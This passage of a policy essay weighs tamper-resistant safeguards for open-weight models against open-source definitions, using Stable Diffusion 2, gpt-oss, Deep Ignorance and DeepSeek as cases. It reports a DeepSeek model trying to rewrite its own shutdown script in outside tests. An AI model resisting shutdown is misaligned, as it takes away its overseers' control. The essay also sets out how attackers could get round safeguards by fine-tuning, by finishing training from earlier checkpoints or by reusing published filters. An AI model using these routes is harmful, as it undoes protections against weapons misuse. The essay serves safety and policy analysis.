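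Gomes proposes putting the controls in computer chips, which would keep a signed record of large training runs and report periodically to an oversight authority. Chips that failed to report would lose some of their capability. The most capable models would be tied to approved installations so that nobody could copy them without authorisation. Gomes says these rules wouldn't restrict what people can build or train, and they might well be harder to evade than a safeguard in the weights. But they conflict with the four freedoms at least as much as hardening does. Tying a model to approved machines removes the freedom to share copies, and a chip that slows down when it misses a check-in is more like the TiVo than a hardened model is. Someone who opposes hardening because it limits users would have little reason to prefer controls in chips.

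### Harm to others, and releases that nobody can undo

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case for limiting users' freedom. They accept that open source has been good for most software, but argue that the same does not hold for models that could help people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Programmers who find a flaw in ordinary software can usually fix it, and most users want the fix. A flaw in a model is harder to repair, and a criminal who benefits from it has no reason to install the new version. Many of the people at risk also never chose to use the model, and a licence between developer and user does not address their interests.

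According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), once somebody downloads a model, its developer can no longer monitor use, limit the rate of use, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. A tamper-resistant safeguard makes up for only one of these losses, the ability to update safeguards later, and does not reveal who is misusing the model.

Lawrence Lessig is an unusual supporter of this position because he founded Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known licences for sharing creative work, and used to sit on the board of the Free Software Foundation. In an interview for Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compared an open-weight model to a bomb that a developer gives away and may have no way to defuse. He saw no contradiction with his earlier views, since believing in Linux doesn't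 commit anyone to sharing every dangerous thing. He said nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. In an essay for *The Economist*, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024), he wrote that the benefits have to be weighed against the risk of misuse, and that "at some point, that risk is clearly too great".

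Lessig broke only partly with openness. He thought current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, and that open models might be the only way for developing countries to get access to AI. He also said techniques that prevent people from removing safeguards might help ease his worry. He is one of the few well-known figures from the free software movement to have commented on tamper resistance, and he supported it. He wanted other measures as well, including kill switches in chips and better methods for controlling AI, so a hardened model alone might not have satisfied him.

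Brooks disagrees about how much evidence a restriction needs. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. When he wrote in August 2025, he could fairly say that experts disagreed about most of the catastrophic risks, but capabilities have risen quickly since then. According to Newsroom America, Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks. Advocates may discount Anthropic's opinion because it sells competing models, but the danger is now harder to call speculative.

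Brooks is closer to Lessig on hardening than his general position suggests. He objects to treating safeguards in the model as "silver bullets", but includes them among many measures, along with prompt filters in applications, blocked financial transactions and controls on the materials for making weapons. He also lists developers who "scrub their datasets". He does not say whether the result would still be fully open, but he evidently has no objection in principle to leaving dangerous material out.

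A developer who hardens a model too broadly with TAR can correct the mistake by publishing the ordinary weights a month later, but nobody can recall the copies of a model released with too little hardening. This favours caution at first. It also favours keeping a trainable version in reserve, which is what makes a TAR model look least open under the Open Source Initiative's standard of equal ability. A promise to publish the ordinary weights by a certain date, unless tests showed a serious danger, might satisfy concerns about both safety and openness, though no developer appears to have made one.

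### Whether safeguards would protect openness

Özcan and colleagues also give advocates a self-interested reason to support safeguards. They argue that the dangers of open models might only become clear after a major misuse, and that a single incident could turn the public against open release and end it. Developers who want to keep publishing weights should therefore invest in making them safer, including through tamper resistance. Özcan and colleagues admit that critics have found existing methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to circumvent, but they think it is much too early to give up on the methods.

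Open-weight models face a real political threat. In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*, names Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and IBM among the companies that signed an open letter supporting open weights. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In November Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Hedlin wants the US government to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority so that it does not leave the field to China.

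If hardening worked, it would help a model meet Amodei's condition of having no dangerous capabilities. Advocates would then have an answer to the most serious argument for restricting open weights. Ng would probably reply that the threat to open models comes from lobbying by closed-model companies, which no safeguard will satisfy. Advocates might also fear that voluntary hardening will become compulsory, which a large company could afford more easily than a university. Safeguards could still be useful despite these objections, but advocates would probably want something in return, such as a legal guarantee that developers may publish models that pass an agreed test.

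All of this depends on whether the safeguards are credible. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risk, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood would cost an attacker about $200. Hardware improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year for the same money. With better training methods as well, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Suppose a developer wants to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years. Today's cost of breaking the safeguard would have to be at least

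- $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000, if only hardware improves, or
- $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000, if training methods improve too.

These figures are roughly 140 and 3,700 times the current $200.

Larger models might be more expensive to attack. The essay assumes that the cost of an attack follows a power law, C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ, where N is the number of weights and C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ weights. If attacking a model with seven billion weights costs $200, a model with 700 billion would reach the lower cost target if k were a little over 1, and the higher one if k were about 1.8. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of k. The essay gives two reasons to expect a low value. Larger models learn more from each example, and they can better reconstruct missing knowledge from related material.

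These estimates cover only the cost of computing, and an attacker would also need suitable data and a laboratory. But they support the essay's conclusion that safeguards are best seen as a way to gain time for other defences. Every developer of capable open-weight models would also have to adopt the safeguards, because an attacker could use a model from any developer that didn't.

Falling costs would help legitimate users too. If a safeguard costs $200 to overcome, a vaccine laboratory with the right to modify the model will hardly notice the expense. If researchers raised the cost to $740,000, the laboratory would be seriously restricted, but on the essay's faster estimate the price would fall to about $10,000 after three years. Nobody can strengthen the safeguard on a model that has already been released, so a developer who wanted to keep the public from training the model on virology for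 longer than that would need a new model with a new safeguard.

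## How past releases combined restriction with openness

Several developers have deliberately limited what a model could do and then published its weights. They mostly limited it by leaving material out of the training data, and did little to make the weights resist further training. Their releases give some idea of what users object to and how much a developer can disclose about a safeguard without undoing it.

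### Stable Diffusion 2

Stable Diffusion is a model that makes images from written descriptions. Stability AI published version 2.0 in November 2022 and called it an "open-source release" in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. The training images came from LAION-5B, a public dataset of captioned images. Before training, Stability AI used an automatic detector to remove sexual images.

Stability AI removed sexual images from its training data but kept images of children. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that this was meant to prevent child abuse images. Fortune (2022) reported that he thought the company had to stop people from generating either children or pornography, because a model that could do both would be a disaster.

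Many users were angry. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* describes accusations of censorship and the Unstable Diffusion community's plan to raise money for unrestricted models. One of the community's moderators argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from painting certain subjects. Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune sexual content back in, and that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model containing both kinds of image.

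A second complaint was that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist, to a prompt no longer gave the look users wanted. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* reported that Stability AI had removed famous modern artists' names from the image labels. Mostaque denied this and said the cause was a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. By his account, OpenAI had trained its old encoder on many pictures by artists and of celebrities, whereas LAION's data for the new one contained few. If he was right, users were protesting against a restriction that nobody had intended, and they couldn't tell from using the model whether it was deliberate. They could look for evidence in LAION's public data, but OpenAI had never disclosed what it trained the old encoder on. In this respect, the more restricted version was also easier to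 study.

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter on sexual images had also "dramatically cut down" the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. Within weeks, Stability AI fine-tuned version 2.0 with a looser filter and released the result as version 2.1. The filter's detector scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, and a copy of the model card on Hugging Face gives the threshold as 0.1 for the earlier training and 0.98 for version 2.1. The new threshold removed only images rated almost certain to be unsafe, rather than any rated slightly suspicious.

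That quick repair was possible because the weights had no tamper resistance. If a developer had made the model slow to learn about naked bodies, it might also have been slow to learn about anatomy, and the developer would have had to start again. But users could restore sexual content by the same method, as Mostaque pointed out, so the filter gave little protection against anyone willing to fine-tune the model.

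Stable Diffusion 2's licence, not the filter on its training data, kept it from being open source in the Open Source Initiative's sense. Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2-1-base* repository lists the licence as "openrail++", one of the "Responsible AI" licences that forbid certain uses. Criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition rules out such restrictions.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls them "open-weight" and says they come under Apache 2.0 and a separate usage policy. OpenAI also released the tokeniser and code for running the models, but kept the training data and training code private. The label "open-weight" is therefore accurate, but the models do not meet the Open Source AI Definition.

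OpenAI again restricted the models mostly through their training data. It reused filters from GPT-4o that remove material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI also trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, knowing that users could undo this training.

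OpenAI then tested how much harm a modified copy could do. Its researchers played an attacker who had expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and it kept its general abilities. Next, they trained it in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in hacking, using competition puzzles. OpenAI concluded that even these versions fell below the "High" risk level in its own policy and added little to what other open-weight models could already do. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method.

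OpenAI's approach to releasing gpt-oss hardly conflicts with the freedom to modify. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the models as "entirely customizable" and recommends them to developers who want to fine-tune. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems. The case for release depended on the model being too weak to be very dangerous after modification. A more capable model might not meet that condition, and its developer would then have to make the weights tamper-resistant, keep them private or accept the risk.

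The data filter seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same cut in biology data, and the two did about equally well on both general and biology tests. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but the result is not very surprising, since half as many biology documents may still contain most facts many times over. The researchers suggest a more encouraging reading, that attackers may not gain quickly by adding biology text back. A vaccine laboratory probably lost very little because of the filter.

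Users mostly seem to have accepted the arrangement, judging by the more than three million downloads a month. The main criticism bearing on openness came from O'Brien and colleagues, who complained that developers who mention safety filters, including OpenAI, don't describe how the filters work, how much they remove or what effect they have. Besides safety, companies' reasons for withholding these details include competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits, according to the same researchers.

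### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues' own release was far more open. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the models with partners at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists 18 models, one ordinary and 17 with filtered data or some other safety measure. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite* gives the licence as Apache 2.0.

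The researchers also published:

- 101 checkpoints from the main phase of training and 11 from the final phase, for most of the models;
- the random weights from which every training run started;
- both original training datasets, without any filtering;
- the code for the filter and for the tests.

O'Brien and colleagues withheld only their dataset of filtered pretraining data, "in an abundance of caution". Someone with the original data and the filter code could probably reconstruct much of it.

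Pythia, an earlier EleutherAI model family with the same architecture as the Deep Ignorance models, was one of the few systems that passed when volunteers checked them against the Open Source AI Definition. The Deep Ignorance models would probably pass too, since the only obvious obstacle is the withheld dataset. The Open Source Initiative expects developers to share any training data they legally can. It lets them withhold data that cannot be shared "for explainable reasons", such as personal information, but doesn't mention danger as a reason. This hardly matters here, because the original datasets are public.

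EleutherAI could be this open because the stakes were low. The models have less knowledge than others of their size, and the blocked subject was fairly harmless biology standing in for weapons knowledge. The researchers say this let them be "relatively transparent". A developer filtering real weapons knowledge out of a leading model would have more to keep secret.

The release gives little evidence of how ordinary users would react to a filtered model. EleutherAI warns that the models do not follow instructions and are not meant for products, and its page for the unfiltered version showed 225 downloads in a month. The intended users are researchers, whom EleutherAI invited to try to break the safeguard. The main attraction for them is having both filtered and unfiltered versions to compare.

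### Releases in 2026

No prominent release in 2026 appears to have advertised tamper resistance. A company that made the claim would have to defend it against every way of changing the model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging with other models and several other methods, and says that current safeguards typically fail across that range.

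Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, came closest. It released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it says anyone can "own, run, and customize". Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says the company is researching whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence, a separation that domain-limited resistance requires. For now, the company relies on safety testing and staged releases, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports.

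DeepSeek has decided to hold back some models if necessary. Its policy, published on 3 December 2026, requires one approval for using a model on DeepSeek's servers and another for releasing its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. In an outside test a week before the policy was published, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of trials with the provider's filters and 40 per cent without them. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters, which suggests that a single approval would not be enough.

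A policy like this leaves users of a released model free to change whatever they like, because they get ordinary weights, primarily under the permissive MIT licence. It disadvantages people who would have used a model that DeepSeek decides not to release, since even a badly hardened model would have been better for them than none.

### The disclosure problem

A developer who wants to be both safe and fully open has to decide how much to publish about the safeguard. How difficult that decision is depends largely on when in training the developer adds the safeguard.

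If a developer trains a model normally and applies TAR at the end, the last checkpoint before TAR still has everything the safeguard was meant to suppress. Publishing that checkpoint makes the safeguard optional, because an attacker can download it instead of the protected model. EleutherAI released six models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of a subject. It made them from three finished models, with two versions of each, and also published the three originals. Publishing the originals is sensible for research, but it would defeat the purpose of a safeguard meant to prevent misuse.

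The Open Source AI Definition gives checkpoints only as an example of what a developer might include, so its wording allows a developer to leave out the last one. Withholding only that checkpoint may not be enough, because if the code and data are public, an attacker can finish the training from an earlier checkpoint. If full training costs *C* and the last published checkpoint comes after a fraction *f* of the training, finishing costs about (1 − *f*) × *C*. Training gpt-oss-120b took OpenAI 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, or $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If OpenAI had published its code, its data and a checkpoint from 90 per cent of the way through, finishing the training would have cost about $420,000.

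An attacker who started from a checkpoint saved before the model was hardened might not even need to finish training it. EleutherAI's ordinary model averaged 37.2 per cent on two tests of biothreat knowledge after the main phase of training and 39.7 per cent at the end. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so the model had most of that knowledge before the final phase began. A developer who hardens a model late in training would therefore have to withhold most of the later checkpoints, making the release much less useful to people who study how models learn.

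Filtering the training data from the start avoids this problem because no checkpoint contains the filtered subject, so the developer can publish all of them. Undoing the filter completely means retraining from scratch, which would cost millions of dollars for a model like gpt-oss-120b but only tens of thousands for one like EleutherAI's. The Open Source Initiative treats retraining as a normal way to fork a system. One of its examples is a user who removes the non-public data and trains a new model on what remains. On that view, retraining counts as forking even when it is expensive.

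But a published filter can also help an attacker find dangerous training data. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be harder for attackers to get than computing time. The dataset they used for their attacks came from a project that reportedly spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. If a developer publishes the filter along with a list of sources, as the Open Source AI Definition requires, an attacker can run the filter on those sources, keep the documents the developer removed and use them for fine-tuning. Those documents would include a lot of harmless text, and all of them would already be public, but the filter would save the attacker much of the searching.

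Keeping the filter secret would make the attacker's work harder, but the model would no longer meet the definition. The developer could perhaps publish the method and withhold only the list of terms and the trained classifier. Outsiders could then judge the general approach, though they couldn't check whether the filter had also removed vaccine research. This partial release would still fall short of the "full specification" of filtering that the definition requires.

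### Five ways to release a restricted model

The table compares five designs, assuming each has a licence like Apache 2.0. "Hardened" means that the developer added tamper resistance to finished weights, as with TAR. The third column applies the standards behind the older definitions. Under these standards, users must get the source a developer would prefer to work from, and obstacles must not make the freedom to modify a pretence.

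| Design | Open Source AI Definition | Older standards | Safety aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened weights alone | Fails, because code and data information are missing | Fails if the developer keeps the ordinary weights | As strong as the hardening; secrecy helps a little |
| Hardened weights with full code and data information | Passes on paper | Doubtful, and worse if the developer keeps the ordinary weights | Lost if the last ordinary checkpoint is public; otherwise limited by fine-tuning and the cost of retraining |
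| Hardened public version, ordinary version for vetted researchers | Passes on paper if code and data information are public | Fails most clearly, because some people get a better version | Same as the hardening, plus the risk of a leak |
| Filtering from the start, everything else open | Passes | Probably passes | Best evidence so far, for broad scientific fields; the filter may help attackers find data |
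| "Open-weight" release with no open-source claim | Usually fails, but nobody claims otherwise | Depends on the safeguard | Depends on the safeguard |

Filtering from the start is the only design that does fairly well in every column. It is also the least flexible, because the developer must choose which subject to filter before paying for training and cannot easily correct a filter that proves too broad.

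The version for vetted researchers looks worst by the older standards, but it may well be the most useful to the vaccine laboratory. With the ordinary weights, the laboratory can do its work, whereas the second design gives it only a right to retrain that it can't afford to use. People who care mainly about equal treatment will dislike this design, though it may appeal to those more concerned with what users can do. A developer of a filtered model could offer something similar. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of closed models could give trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge, which the model would read as part of the prompt. A laboratory that runs a filtered open-weight model on its own machines could use the same database, and a leak would expose documents rather than a more dangerous model.

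The last design avoids the argument about labels. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, and few people seem to have accused the company of misleading anyone about the licence. But an honest label doesn't help a user whose fine-tuning fails, so a developer who hardened the weights would still need to say which kinds of training the weights resist.

### Missing knowledge and obstructed learning

Filtering does well in the table partly because, under the definitions, a missing subject counts against a model less than a blocked one. Mostaque's defence of Stable Diffusion 2 gives a good reason for this. He compared the model to a pizza base to which users could add their own toppings, and said that adding content to a model is much easier than removing it. Casper and colleagues likewise report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Leaving material out can therefore widen the range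 of models people can make. A base model trained without sexual images suits both people who want none and people willing to add them, while one trained on many suits only the second group.

The safety case for filtering out virology is that adding it back is hard, which undermines the defence that users can simply teach the model virology themselves. Adding it back could be hard for attackers but easy for legitimate users if the users had much better data or more computing power. That may be true of a pharmaceutical company, but probably not of a small university laboratory.

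Why the learning is slow also matters. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that missing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning. They built a model whose weights contained no information about the harmful data, yet it recovered the harmful ability in a single training step.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and has a certain ability when *w* = 1. Its loss is ½(*w* − 1)². The developer releases it with *w* = 0, so it lacks the ability. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves *w* to 1, which gives the model the ability. Now suppose the developer writes the weight as *w* = 0.01 × *v* and releases *v* = 0. The model gives the same answers as before, but the same step moves *w* only to 0.0001. At that step size,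 getting within 1 per cent of the target takes about 46,000 steps. An attacker who noticed the change could reach the target in one step by using a step size of 10,000.

Both developers left the knowledge out of their models. Every developer leaves something out, since no model contains everything. But the second developer also changed the weights to make the model harder to teach, and the only purpose of that change is to slow the user down. This is much closer to the locked devices and obfuscated code that the older definitions condemn.

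Real filtered models are harder to classify. O'Brien and colleagues' models learned biothreat material slowly, but any model of that size might take as long to learn an unfamiliar science. Researchers could check by training one model without virology and another without, say, geology, then teaching each its missing subject from a similar amount of text. If both learned at about the same speed, it would be hard to say that the filter had obstructed anything. The vaccine laboratory would still face thousands of steps of training, but its complaint would be that the developer had left out something useful, a complaint users of free software have always been able to make.

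Some researchers have tried to go further than filtering by teaching models false information about dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues trained two of the Deep Ignorance models this way, with little success. If the method improved, it would restrict users more than filtering does. A laboratory can add facts that a model lacks, but it has to find false ones before it can correct them, and it might rely on a wrong answer in the meantime. The developer could prevent that by publishing the false documents, as full openness about the data would require, but an attacker could then read them and learn which answers not to trust.
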